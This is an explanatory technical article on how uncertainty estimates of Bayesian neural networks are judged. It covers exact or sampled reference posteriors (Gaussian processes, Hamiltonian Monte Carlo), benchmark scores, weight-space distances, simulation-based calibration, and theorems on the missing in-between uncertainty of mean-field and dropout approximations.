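# Testing machine-learning uncertainty: comparison with exact posteriors, benchmark scores and weight-space distances

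## What is being judged when a model's uncertainty is evaluated?

Many machine-learning models attach probabilities to their predictions. A classifier may give a scan an 80% probability of showing a tumour. A regression model, which predicts a number instead of a category, may predict a temperature of 14 degrees for tomorrow, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The probabilities a model assigns to the possible outcomes for a given input form its predictive distribution, and evaluating the model's uncertainty means judging that distribution.

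A model's uncertainty is harder to judge than its accuracy. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a tumour, finding out whether the patient has one doesn't show whether 80% was the right number. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) notes that the true uncertainty is usually not available for comparison. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, and the choice of substitute can change the conclusion. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) and *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) studied the same method for giving neural networks uncertainty estimates, but tested it in different ways and reached different conclusions.

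### Noise and lack of data

Suppose one coin has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another, possibly bent, has never been tossed. A sensible forecaster would give both a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Ten heads in a row would barely change the forecast for the first coin but could change the forecast for the second a lot.

The next toss of a well-tested coin is uncertain because of noise, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. An untested coin also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In classification, according to *JUCAL* (2026), wrong labels and overlap between classes cause aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more examples of the same sort does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as more data are collected.

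The boundary between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to missing knowledge depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone knows the coin's exact physical state. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give radioactive decay as an exception, because in standard quantum mechanics no richer model removes its randomness.

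### Averaging over the posterior

Bayesian inference deals with lack of data by averaging over many candidate models. For a neural network, the candidates are settings of its weights, the adjustable numbers that training fixes. Write θ for all the weights together and D for the training data. The modeller starts with a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights chosen before the data arrive, often an independent Gaussian for each weight. The likelihood p(D|θ) is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to the observed data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

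p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network treated in this way. Its predictive distribution for an outcome y at an input x is an average over the posterior:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Suppose there are only two candidate settings, equally probable given the data. One predicts 12 degrees for tomorrow and the other 16, and both have a noise variance of 1. The averaged prediction has a mean of 14 and a variance of 5, of which 1 comes from the noise and 4 from the disagreement between the candidates. Haußmann and colleagues give the general rule, the law of total variance. The aleatoric part is the noise variance averaged over the posterior, and the epistemic part is the variance of the candidates' mean predictions.

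Ordinary training skips the averaging and looks for one good setting of the weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) show in *Laplace Redux* that the usual penalty on large weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior, so training with the penalty searches for a peak of the posterior. A single setting has no spread, so the epistemic part of the variance disappears.

The integral in the full recipe has an exact formula for linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, but not for a neural network, because of the nonlinear functions between layers. Evaluating it on a grid is also infeasible, since ten values for each of 100 weights already gives 10¹⁰⁰ points, and practical networks have millions of weights. Z is itself an integral over every possible setting of the weights, so we can't compute even the height of the posterior at a single point, although the relative heights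 of two points are easy to compute. Averaging predictions over settings drawn from the posterior would be simple, but drawing those settings is hard.

### Ways to approximate the average

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(θ), picked from a family that the modeller specifies in advance. The selection minimises the KL divergence from q to the posterior, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero only when they are equal. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, because it contains Z. The standard way round is to maximise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

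ELBO(q) = Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ|xₙ,θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The sum rewards weights that explain the training data, and the subtracted term penalises departures from the prior. The ELBO and the unknown divergence add up to log Z, which does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount.

Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) gives every weight in q its own independent Gaussian. A layer with 2,500 weights then needs 5,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each weight, while a Gaussian that included every correlation would need about 3.1 million. Blundell and colleagues introduced Bayes by Backprop, a practical algorithm for training such distributions, in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). The 2020 dispute centres on MFVI.

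Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step. In Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), described in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) also leave dropout on at prediction time. They run the same input through the network many times and take the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as model uncertainty. They interpret this procedure as a form of variational inference, though Foong and colleagues note that its objective is not strictly an evidence lower bound (ELBO).

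A deep ensemble needs no prior or posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. They train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights and average their predicted probabilities. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) report in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that other researchers have since interpreted the ensemble as a rough estimate of the Bayesian integral.

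The Laplace approximation starts with an already trained network. It centers a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss there, so a sharper minimum gives a narrower Gaussian. Daxberger and colleagues stress that the method is convenient because it works even on a network downloaded off the shelf.

Stochastic-gradient sampling uses training steps to draw samples of a model's weights. In its best-known version, which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011, each update is an ordinary training step on a small batch of data plus Gaussian noise. The noise keeps the weights moving, so their successive values describe a distribution instead of converging to a point, as *Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2022) explains. Small batches make the method computationally practical, but they slow convergence and may introduce bias.

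### Weight space and function space

All of these methods work with weights, while users care about predictions. The difference shows up in a network with just two weights:

f(x) = w₁ · max(0, w₂x)

With (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3), the output is 6x for positive x and zero otherwise. Any other pair of positive numbers whose product is 6, such as (3, 2) or (1, 6), gives the same output. These pairs form a curve in weight space, the set of all pairs (w₁, w₂), but a single point in function space, the set of input-output functions that the pairs compute.

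Distance between weights can be a poor guide to distance between functions. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) are about 3.2 apart in weight space but compute the same function. The settings (2, 3) and (2, 2) are only 1 apart, but for positive x the first computes 6x and the second computes 4x.

Larger networks have this redundancy throughout. Laurent and colleagues use the term "weight-space symmetry" for a change of weights that leaves the function unchanged. Rescaling, as in the example, is one kind. Another is reordering the units within a layer. A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings, and each one turns a peak of the posterior into another peak just like it.

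Rescaling causes more trouble than reordering, because a Gaussian prior on the weights assigns different densities to the rescaled settings. With a standard Gaussian on each weight, the prior density at (2, 3) is about 160,000 times that at (1, 6). The approximation can also differ between these settings. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, analyse the same two-weight network with a common version of the Laplace method that chooses the width of the prior from the training data. The uncertainty it produces depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for (2, 3) and (3, 2) but 37 for (1, 6), so the same function receives two different uncertainties. Pal and Rai correct this by rescaling the network to a standard form before fitting the Gaussian.

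### A poor model or poor inference

A BNN can give bad uncertainty estimates because its model, including the prior, is wrong. It can also give them when the model is fine but the approximation to its posterior is poor. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues say that the quality of BNN uncertainty depends on both the prior and the approximation.

A model can be wrong even when inference is exact. If we fit straight lines to data that follow a curve, the exact posterior narrows around the best line as the data grow, until the model is very confident in wrong predictions. A careless prior can cause similar problems. Foong and colleagues put a standard Gaussian prior, a common choice, on every weight of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units. Under this prior, the output at the origin has a standard deviation of about 1,000, while modellers normally scale the data to a standard deviation of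 about 1.

Inference error is the gap between the approximate predictive distribution and the exact predictive, which is obtained by averaging over the exact posterior of the same model and prior. Fidelity here means how small that gap is. A model can have high fidelity and predict badly if the exact predictive is bad, and it can also predict well with low fidelity. Foong and colleagues concede that an unreasonable prior and a poor approximation might combine to give useful uncertainty estimates that bear little relation to exact inference. They set that case aside, which is fair for a study of inference, but anyone trying to explain a good result has to consider it.

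For methods that pick an approximation from a fixed family, such as MFVI and MC dropout, Foong and colleagues divide inference error further with two criteria. The family must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the method must select a good one. They judge approximations in function space, by whether they preserve the features of the exact predictions that matter for the task.

The two-weight network shows why that definition matters. Suppose plentiful data at positive inputs fix the product w₁w₂ near 6. The posterior then lies along a curve in weight space, with high values of one weight going with low values of the other. The mean-field family, which treats the weights as independent Gaussians, cannot follow this curve. But two narrow Gaussians centred on (2, 3) would keep the product close to 6 and get the predictions nearly right, so the family may well contain a good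 approximation by that definition. Maximising the ELBO may or may not find it.

Failing each criterion also requires a different fix. If the family contains no suitable member, a better optimiser or a different objective cannot help, and the modeller needs another family or another network. If the family contains a good member but the method doesn't select it, the modeller needs to change the objective or the optimiser. A mathematical proof can establish what a family contains, but finding out what a method selects usually takes an experiment.

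### Three yardsticks and the 2020 disagreement

A function-space comparison measures fidelity directly by comparing an approximate predictive distribution, at chosen inputs, with the exact predictive for the same model and prior, or with the nearest available substitute. Foong and colleagues did this on small regression problems, using references from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate sampler, and from the Gaussian process that a BNN approaches as its layers widen. They looked especially for in-between uncertainty, which is higher uncertainty in a gap between two regions of data than at the data. Because both distributions come from the same model and prior, a large discrepancy suggests an error in the inference, provided the reference is sound. The method does not test whether the model was worth approximating, and trustworthy references are very hard to obtain for large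 networks.

Benchmark scores compare predictions with outcomes on data the model was not trained on. Two common scores are log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gave more probability to what happened, and calibration, which measures whether events given 80% occur about 80% of the time. Scores need no reference posterior, so they can be used on networks of any size, and they measure the quality of predictions, which is what most users care about. Farquhar and colleagues used results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compare mean-field methods with methods that keep some correlations between weights. They stated their assumption that a worse approximation of the posterior should lead to significantly worse performance. This assumption is the weak point in their argument because a score depends on the model, the prior and the inference together, and errors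 in them can offset each other.

Weight-space distance directly compares an approximation with the posterior over weights. Farquhar and colleagues drew weights from the posterior of small networks with HMC, fitted one Gaussian with correlations and one without, and measured how much worse the second fit was. This separates the effect of the mean-field assumption from the rest of the training procedure more cleanly than the other two yardsticks do. But it measures that effect in weights, and as we saw with the two-weight network, a distance between weights can track a difference in predictions only loosely.

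Using these tools, the two groups disagreed about MFVI in deep networks. Farquhar and colleagues argued that depth makes up for a simple weight distribution, because a complicated function can turn independent weights into rich predictions. They considered MFVI quite appropriate for large-scale deep learning, especially for classification. Foong and colleagues held that MFVI can lose qualitative features of the exact predictive in both shallow and deeper networks.

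Each side objected to the other's evidence. In their 2021 talk *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues said that performance on benchmarks such as ImageNet is not the same as accurate posterior inference. Farquhar and colleagues objected that the experiments in the Foong group's earlier paper used few data points and small networks, far from the settings in which people mostly use deep learning, but admitted that a function-space reference is harder to obtain in those settings.

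The two groups disagree on a narrow question, which is how far evidence from one setting applies to another. Both hold that weights matter only through the predictions they produce, and Farquhar and colleagues emphasised that their analysis contradicts none of the Foong group's proofs. Their set-ups also differed in ways unrelated to how they judged uncertainty. Foong and colleagues scaled their priors differently and left out tempering, an adjustment that changes how much the data count relative to the prior. A different prior gives a different exact posterior, so the two groups were not always approximating the same one.

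## Where does a reference posterior come from, and how is a model compared with it?

Measuring fidelity requires the exact predictive distribution of a stated model and prior, or a close approximation. A few simple models have a formula for this distribution. For neural networks, researchers either use a related model that has a formula or sample from the posterior for a very long time.

### Models with an exact formula

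Take a straight line through the origin, y = wx plus noise with a variance of 1, and put a standard Gaussian prior on the slope w. After N observations, the posterior over w is a Gaussian with variance v and mean μ:

v = 1 / (1 + Σₙ xₙ²),  μ = v · Σₙ xₙyₙ

A single observation of y = 2 at x = 2 gives the slope a posterior mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2. At x = 3, the height of the line then has a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. Anyone can run an approximate method on the same problem and check its answer against these numbers.

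But linear regression is too simple for some checks. The variance of this line is vx², which is smallest at x = 0 regardless of where the data lie. Foong and colleagues note that the predictive variance in Bayesian linear regression is always convex, so it can't be higher in a gap between data points than at the points on both sides.

A Gaussian process is more flexible. It is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The modeller specifies a kernel k(x, x′), the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′. If the noise is Gaussian with variance s², the exact posterior variance at a new input x* is:

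V[f(x*)] = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k*

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and k* holds those between x* and each training input. Suppose there is one training point, the prior variance is 1 everywhere and s² is 0.25. At an input whose kernel value with the training point is 0.8, the variance falls to 1 − 0.64/1.25, or about 0.49. At an input whose kernel value is zero, it stays at 1. The formula is slow to compute for large data sets because the computing time for the matrix inverse, with standard methods, grows with the cube of the number of training points.

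### The infinite-width limit

A neural network's output is a weighted sum over the units in its last hidden layer. If the weights are independent and there are many units, the sum is close to Gaussian under the prior, just as the total of many dice is. As the layers widen, the network approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture and the prior. Foong and colleagues use the fact that, for regression with Gaussian noise, the network's posterior also converges to that of the Gaussian process. The formula above then gives the exact predictive distribution for an infinitely wide network.

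The limit exists only if the prior variance of each weight shrinks as the layers widen. With unit-variance weights, a sum of N_in terms has a variance proportional to N_in, which grows without bound. Foong and colleagues therefore give each weight in a layer with N_in inputs the prior N(0, σ²/N_in), where σ² is a constant, so that the factor of N_in cancels.

The same calculation shows why the common N(0, 1) prior gives such extreme functions. Consider the network from the previous section, with four hidden layers of 50 units that each output max(0, a) for an input a. At the origin, the inputs to the first hidden layer contain only the biases, so their variance is 1. The max operation halves the mean square, and the next layer adds up 50 such terms and a bias, which gives a variance of 50 × ½ + 1 = 26. Repeating this step gives variances of 651, then 16,276, then 406,901 at the output. The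 standard deviation at the output is therefore about 640, the same order of magnitude as the 1,000 given earlier. If the weights instead have variance 2/50 and the biases are unchanged, the variances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the standard deviation at the output is about 2.2.

The limiting Gaussian process gives the posterior of a different model, because real networks have layers of finite width. Foong and colleagues therefore ran HMC on their networks of width 50 as well, and found close agreement for one and two hidden layers. The agreement is good evidence for both references, since the two have different sources of error, finite width for the Gaussian process and poor sampling for HMC. The researchers could not ensure that HMC had converged in deeper networks, so they relied on the Gaussian process alone for those. Classification is harder still, because the exact formula doesn't apply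 when the noise isn't Gaussian, as with class labels.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, step by step

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples by moving repeatedly from one weight setting to another. The rules for these moves ensure that, in the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The rules use only the relative heights of the posterior, so the unknown constant Z cancels.

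HMC uses equations from mechanics to choose its moves, treating the weights θ as the position of a particle with momentum m. The log posterior, up to a constant, is ℓ(θ) = log p(D|θ) + log p(θ). One iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a fresh momentum, with an independent standard Gaussian number for each weight.
2. Simulate the particle's motion with many small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each step adds (Δ/2)∇ℓ(θ) to m, then adds Δm to θ, then adds (Δ/2)∇ℓ(θ) to m again, using the gradient at the new position.
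3. Accept the final position θ′, where the momentum is m′, with probability min{1, exp[ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ) + ½‖m‖² − ½‖m′‖²]}. If the proposal fails, record the old position again.

If the target is a standard Gaussian in one dimension, then ℓ(θ) = −θ²/2 and the gradient is −θ. One step with Δ = 0.5, starting at θ = 1 with m = 0.5, lowers the momentum to 0.25, moves the position to 1.125, and then lowers the momentum to about −0.03. The exponent in step 3 is about −0.008, so the acceptance probability is about 99%.

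If the simulation were perfect, the exponent would be zero and every proposal would be accepted. Finite steps introduce an error, and the accept-or-reject rule corrects for it exactly. Larger steps take less computation but lead to more rejections. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found an average acceptance probability of 72% on an image task with a step size of 0.00001, and 12.5% with steps 50 times as large.

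### HMC on a modern network

Izmailov and colleagues used 512 TPU devices, Google's machine-learning chips, to run HMC on much larger networks than those in earlier work. Their main tasks were sorting small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) and classifying film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB).

They set the length of each trajectory to π/2 times the standard deviation of the prior. If the target were a round Gaussian as wide as the prior, this length would make each sample independent of the last. On CIFAR-10 the prior variance was 1/5 and the step size 0.00001, so each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and every step needed a gradient over the whole training set. One sample took about an hour. The team ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The whole run was equivalent to over 60 million epochs, or passes through the data, while ordinary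 training of the same network took 500. On IMDB, a narrower prior reduced the number of steps per sample to 24,836, and the team kept 1,200 samples.

To make the posterior well defined, they also left out data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, and replaced batch normalization, which makes the output for one training example depend on the others in its batch. The resulting reference applies to this modified model, so it isn't direct evidence about the posterior of a network trained in the standard way, if such a posterior exists.

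### Did the chains converge?

HMC is guaranteed to sample from the posterior only in the limit of an infinitely long run. To look for signs that a finite run was too short, Izmailov and colleagues used R-hat, which compares several chains with different random starts. Let M be the number of chains, W the average variance within a chain and B the variance of the chains' means. For long chains, the version they used is approximately:

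R-hat ≈ ((M + 1)/M) · (W + B)/W − 1/M

Two chains might track the probability of "cat" for one photograph, each with a variance of 0.01. If their means are 0.50 and 0.52, B is 0.0002 and R-hat is 1.03. If their means are 0.4 and 0.6, B is 0.02 and R-hat is 4, which suggests that the chains are stuck in different regions.

The chains matched more closely in their predictions than in their weights. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predictive probabilities on CIFAR-10 and about 98% on IMDB. Most weights also had a small R-hat, but for some it was so large that the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions in weight space.

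Symmetry partly explains how chains can disagree about individual weights while making the same predictions, because two chains may be near different orderings of the same hidden units. But the chains also produced varied predictions without jumping between isolated peaks, so Izmailov and colleagues suggested that the posterior contains large connected regions.

*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows how surplus units can make a posterior easier to explore. In its simplest example, a linear network with M hidden units computes βx, where β is the sum of M terms, each the product of one unit's two weights. With one hidden unit, the posterior over the two weights has a butterfly shape. As units are added, many combinations of weights give the same β, and the distribution of any one unit's two weights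 becomes rounder and closer to the prior. For a fitted slope β, the covariance between a unit's two weights is β/M, so for a slope of 1 it falls from 1 with one unit to 0.02 with 50.

None of this proves that the HMC samples represent the whole posterior. The three chains could agree perfectly and still all miss the same region. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered regions might contain most of the posterior probability, and that MCMC generally cannot rule this out. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities also did not meet the 1.1 threshold. Gillis and Trappenberg still described the study as a gold-standard reference in 2026. That seems fair if "gold standard" means the best available, but a small discrepancy between a model and these samples may come from an error in the reference.

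### Cheaper samplers

HMC has not become a routine reference because it requires so much computation. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for sampling in Bayesian deep learning, says that HMC and its self-tuning variant, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), were slow in high dimensions and hard to configure. Other common samplers often got stuck in regions of low probability.

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, made sampling faster by starting each chain from a different network already fitted by ordinary training. In the microcanonical dynamics, the weights move at constant speed, and the gradient and some random noise change only their direction. Each chain takes 60,000 steps, of which the first 50,000 are for warm-up and tuning. On a protein data set, sampling took about 20 minutes, compared with 153 minutes for a similar ensemble using NUTS. The regression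 networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units, but the paper also reports sampling text models with up to about 106,000 weights.

Some of the speed comes from omitting the accept-or-reject rule, which requires smaller steps as the number of weights grows. Omitting it leaves a small bias in the samples, which the method limits by controlling the numerical error of each step. Combining short chains that rarely move between peaks is also a problem, because each chain gets equal weight in the average even if one peak contains far more posterior probability than another. The evaluation relied mainly on held-out data, where the method's scores matched or beat those of the NUTS ensemble on the regression tasks. Good scores make the method attractive for prediction, but they don't show that it can replace HMC as a reference.

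Each step of this sampler still uses the whole training set. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, tried small batches instead, letting the randomness of the batches replace the noise the sampler normally adds. They proved that, in an idealised version with infinitely small steps, this leaves the target distribution unchanged if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but uneven noise shifts it.

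The team measured this error on three ten-dimensional distributions with known answers, using the squared error in the average of θ² divided by the true variance of θ². On the Rosenbrock distribution, the error was 0.002 when the noise was the same in every coordinate but 0.302 when it differed between coordinates. Rescaling each coordinate by an estimate of its noise reduced the error to 0.046, still about 150 times the full-batch version's 0.0003. Unlike a benchmark score, this test directly measures whether a sampler reaches its target, though ten dimensions are very few for a neural network.

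### Measuring the gap

For regression, Foong and colleagues compare the spread of the predictions at an input x. They define the overconfidence ratio as:

γ(x) = √(V_ref[f(x)] / V_approx[f(x)])

If the reference variance is 0.25 and the approximate variance is 0.01, γ is 5, so the approximate standard deviation is a fifth of what it should be. A value below 1 means the approximation is underconfident. The ratio must be computed at many inputs, because opposite errors can cancel in a summary. A method with γ = 5 in a gap and γ = 0.2 at the data has a geometric mean of exactly 1. Foong and colleagues used 300 points along a line through two clusters of data and plotted the whole range of values. Since γ compares only variances, the mean must be checked separately.

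For classification, Izmailov and colleagues use two measures. Top-class agreement is the fraction of the n test inputs for which the reference p̂ and the approximation p give the highest probability to the same class:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ p̂(j|xᵢ) = argmaxⱼ p(j|xᵢ)]

Total variation compares all the probabilities:

TV = (1/n) Σᵢ ½ Σⱼ |p̂(j|xᵢ) − p(j|xᵢ)|

Suppose the reference gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the approximation gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The top classes agree, but the total variation is ½(0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.4 because the approximation is far too confident. Conversely, the two-class predictions (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) have different top classes but a total variation of only 0.02. Total variation is therefore usually more informative than top-class agreement for judging uncertainty.

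Sampling error in the reference limits how finely these measures can distinguish methods. When Izmailov and colleagues compared one HMC chain on CIFAR-10 with the other two combined, they found 94.0% agreement and a total variation of 0.074. An approximation with similar figures would be about as close to the reference as one HMC chain is to the others. They also used these measures to compare methods that need less computation with HMC, and a later section covers the results.

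All three measures assume that the reference and the approximation use the same model and prior. Far from the data, the variance of a Gaussian process returns to its prior variance. If the prior standard deviation there is 1 for the reference and 10 for the other model, γ will be 0.1 even if both inferences are perfect. An N(0, 1) prior on the weights of a deep network could produce a much larger mismatch against a reference with scaled weights. The training data and likelihood must also match. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues gave HMC and MFVI the same prior variance and 40,960 training images.

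### Checking inference without a reference

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests inference on simulated data, for which the true weights are known. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure that works for any method that can produce posterior samples.

1. Draw a "true" parameter setting θ̃ from the prior.
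2. Simulate a data set from the model with those parameters.
3. Run the inference method on the simulated data and draw L samples from its approximate posterior.
4. Choose a one-dimensional quantity g(θ) and count how many of the L samples have a value below g(θ̃). This count is the rank, between 0 and L.
5. Repeat for many simulated data sets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Under exact inference, the histogram should be flat apart from random variation. The true setting was drawn from the prior and used to simulate the data, so given those data, it has the same distribution as a posterior sample. The true value and the L sampled values are then L + 1 independent draws from one distribution. If there are no ties, the true value has probability 1/(L + 1) of taking each rank among them.

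The shape of an uneven histogram helps diagnose the error. Approximate posteriors that are too narrow give a U shape, because the true value falls near or beyond their edges too often. For Gaussian posteriors with the correct mean but half the correct standard deviation, about 41% of the true values would fall in the outer 10% of ranks. Posteriors that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and shifted posteriors give a slope. Successive samples from a Markov chain are correlated, which can also produce peaks at the edges, so Talts and colleagues recommend keeping only widely spaced samples.

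In their experiments, the test detected a failure even in a simple linear regression. Using 10,000 simulated data sets and 100 posterior samples for each, it showed that an automatic form of variational inference badly underestimated the slope. HMC passed the test on the same model.

For a BNN, a natural choice of g(θ) is the network's output at a fixed input, such as a point in a gap between the training inputs. The tester draws a network's weights from the prior, computes its outputs at the training inputs and adds noise to create the data. After fitting the approximate method to these data, the tester ranks the original network's output at the fixed input among the outputs sampled by the method. Reordering the hidden units can't affect this rank because it doesn't change the network's output. Ranking individual weights would be much less useful, because a chain confined to one ordering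 of the hidden units could fail the test while giving perfect predictions.

The test avoids computing an exact reference but requires many fits. This is manageable for a small network or a fast approximation, especially since the fits can run in parallel. Repeating the CIFAR-10 run hundreds of times would take far too much computation.

A flat histogram can also be misleading. If a method ignores the data and always returns samples from the prior, the ranks of any quantity that depends only on the parameters are perfectly uniform, because the true parameters also came from the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, solve this problem by using quantities that also depend on the data, especially the likelihood of the simulated data. That likelihood is usually higher under the true parameters than under random draws from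 the prior, so the ranks cluster at the high end. They prove that a suitable choice of quantities can in principle detect any error in the posterior, but the tester still has to find a quantity that reveals the particular error.

Checking parameters one at a time can miss errors in how they vary together. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which ran the test with 999 simulations, notes that uniform ranks for each parameter are necessary but not sufficient for a correct joint posterior. In the earlier example of a two-weight network whose data fix the product of the weights near 6, an approximation could give each weight the right spread but treat the two as independent. It would pass a test on either weight alone but fail a test on their product, which determines the function.

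SBC also averages over data sets simulated from the prior, and a method may work on most of these but fail on the real one. This is a serious concern for BNNs with N(0, 1) weights, since the simulated functions may look nothing like the real data. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a version for a particular data set. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the procedure. The tester draws parameters from the approximate posterior given the real data, simulates new data from them, fits the model to the real and simulated data together, and ranks the drawn parameters within the new posterior. This concentrates the test on plausible parameters, but a method that always returns the prior could still pass unless the tester also ranks a quantity that depends on the data.

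Modrák and colleagues point out that a failed test doesn't by itself show whether the fault is in the simulator, the code for the model or the inference algorithm. They also stress that SBC can't detect a mismatch between the model and the process that generated the real data, because every simulated data set comes from the model.

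## What do simple regression tests reveal about approximate inference?

A sanity check takes only one or a few fits, whereas simulation-based calibration can take hundreds. The tester fits a method to a small regression problem where we know roughly how exact inference behaves, then checks whether the method's predictions share a particular property of the exact ones. The best-known check looks for in-between uncertainty.

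### A gap between two clusters

Suppose a data set has one cluster of points near x = −1, another near x = 1, and none in between. Many functions fit both clusters, and some rise in the middle while others dip. Averaging over them should give more uncertainty at x = 0 than at either cluster. As an example of where this uncertainty matters, Foong and colleagues give the search for good settings for a machine-learning model, which often requires predictions for untried values between tried ones.

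They proved that two popular approximations can't produce this pattern in networks with one hidden layer. Write the network as:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ ψ(aᵢ(x)) + b,  with ψ(a) = max(0, a)

Here aᵢ(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, and ψ is the ReLU function. V[f(x)] is the variance of the output under the approximate posterior, excluding observation noise.

Theorem 1 covers the mean-field family, in which every weight and bias has its own independent Gaussian. Take two inputs p and q, and a point r on the line segment between them. Then V[f(r)] ≤ V[f(p)] + V[f(q)] if either of these conditions holds:

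- The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q are.
- The segment crosses a plane on which one input equals zero, at right angles to that plane, and r is closer to the plane than both p and q are.

Theorem 2 covers MC dropout applied to the hidden units but not the inputs. In that case the variance V[f(x)] is a convex function of x, so on any line segment it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two endpoints.

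If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, the mean-field variance in the middle is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, a standard deviation of about 0.14. With dropout, the standard deviation there is at most 0.1. Exact inference might give 1. Choosing a different optimiser, regulariser or prior can't change these limits, because they hold for every distribution in each approximating family. Theorem 1 therefore also applies to other methods that use independent Gaussians, including the Laplace approximation when it ignores correlations.

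The mean-field limit covers only part of some gaps. With clusters at −1 and 3, it applies only between −1 and 1, because points beyond 1 are farther from the origin than the nearer cluster is. With dropout on the inputs, the variance need no longer be convex, but at the origin it still can't exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround the origin.

Foong and colleagues also checked the theorems numerically. Instead of using the usual training objective, the ELBO, they trained networks of 50 hidden units only to match a target variance curve with a hump in the middle. Both families gave too little variance near the origin and too much away from it, so the ELBO can't have caused the failure.

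### Why independent weights remove the hump

The proof of Theorem 2 uses the law of total variance. Let θ_in stand for the weights and biases of the first layer. Then:

V[f(x)] = E[V[f(x)|θ_in]] + V[E[f(x)|θ_in]]

Without dropout on the inputs, the first layer is fixed, so the second term is zero. The output weights are independent of one another, so the first term is a plain sum:

V[f(x)] = Σᵢ V[wᵢ] ψ(aᵢ(x))² + V[b]

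The square of a ReLU is zero for negative a and a² for positive a, so it is convex. Since aᵢ(x) is linear in x apart from the bias, ψ(aᵢ(x))² is convex in x too. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, which completes the proof. Intuitively, a ReLU unit that is active in the gap has a larger output at one of the two clusters, so it adds more variance at that cluster than in the gap.

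Correlated weights avoid the problem. Consider a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = w₁ max(0, x + 1) + w₂ max(0, x)

The output is 0 at x = −1, w₁ at x = 0, and 2w₁ + w₂ at x = 1. If w₁ has a variance of 1 and w₂ always equals −2w₁, the output's variance is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Each sampled function is a tent of random height that equals 0 at both clusters. If the weights are independent, the variance at x = 1 is 4V[w₁] + V[w₂], at least four times the variance in the middle.

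Theorem 1 needs a longer proof because the mean-field family also makes the first layer random. The first term of the decomposition is still convex, but the second becomes Σᵢ E[wᵢ]² V[ψ(aᵢ(x))], and these variances are not convex. Let λ be the position along the segment, with λ = 0 at the origin or the plane. The theorem's conditions ensure that the variance of aᵢ is the same at λ and −λ. Foong and colleagues showed that if the mean of aᵢ rises with λ, the variance of the unit's output grows along the positive side and is at least as large at λ as at −λ. The output variance at r therefore can't exceed the variance at the positive end. If the mean falls with λ, the variance at the negative end is the upper limit. A network usually contains units of both kinds, so the bound is the sum of the variances at the two ends instead of the larger one.

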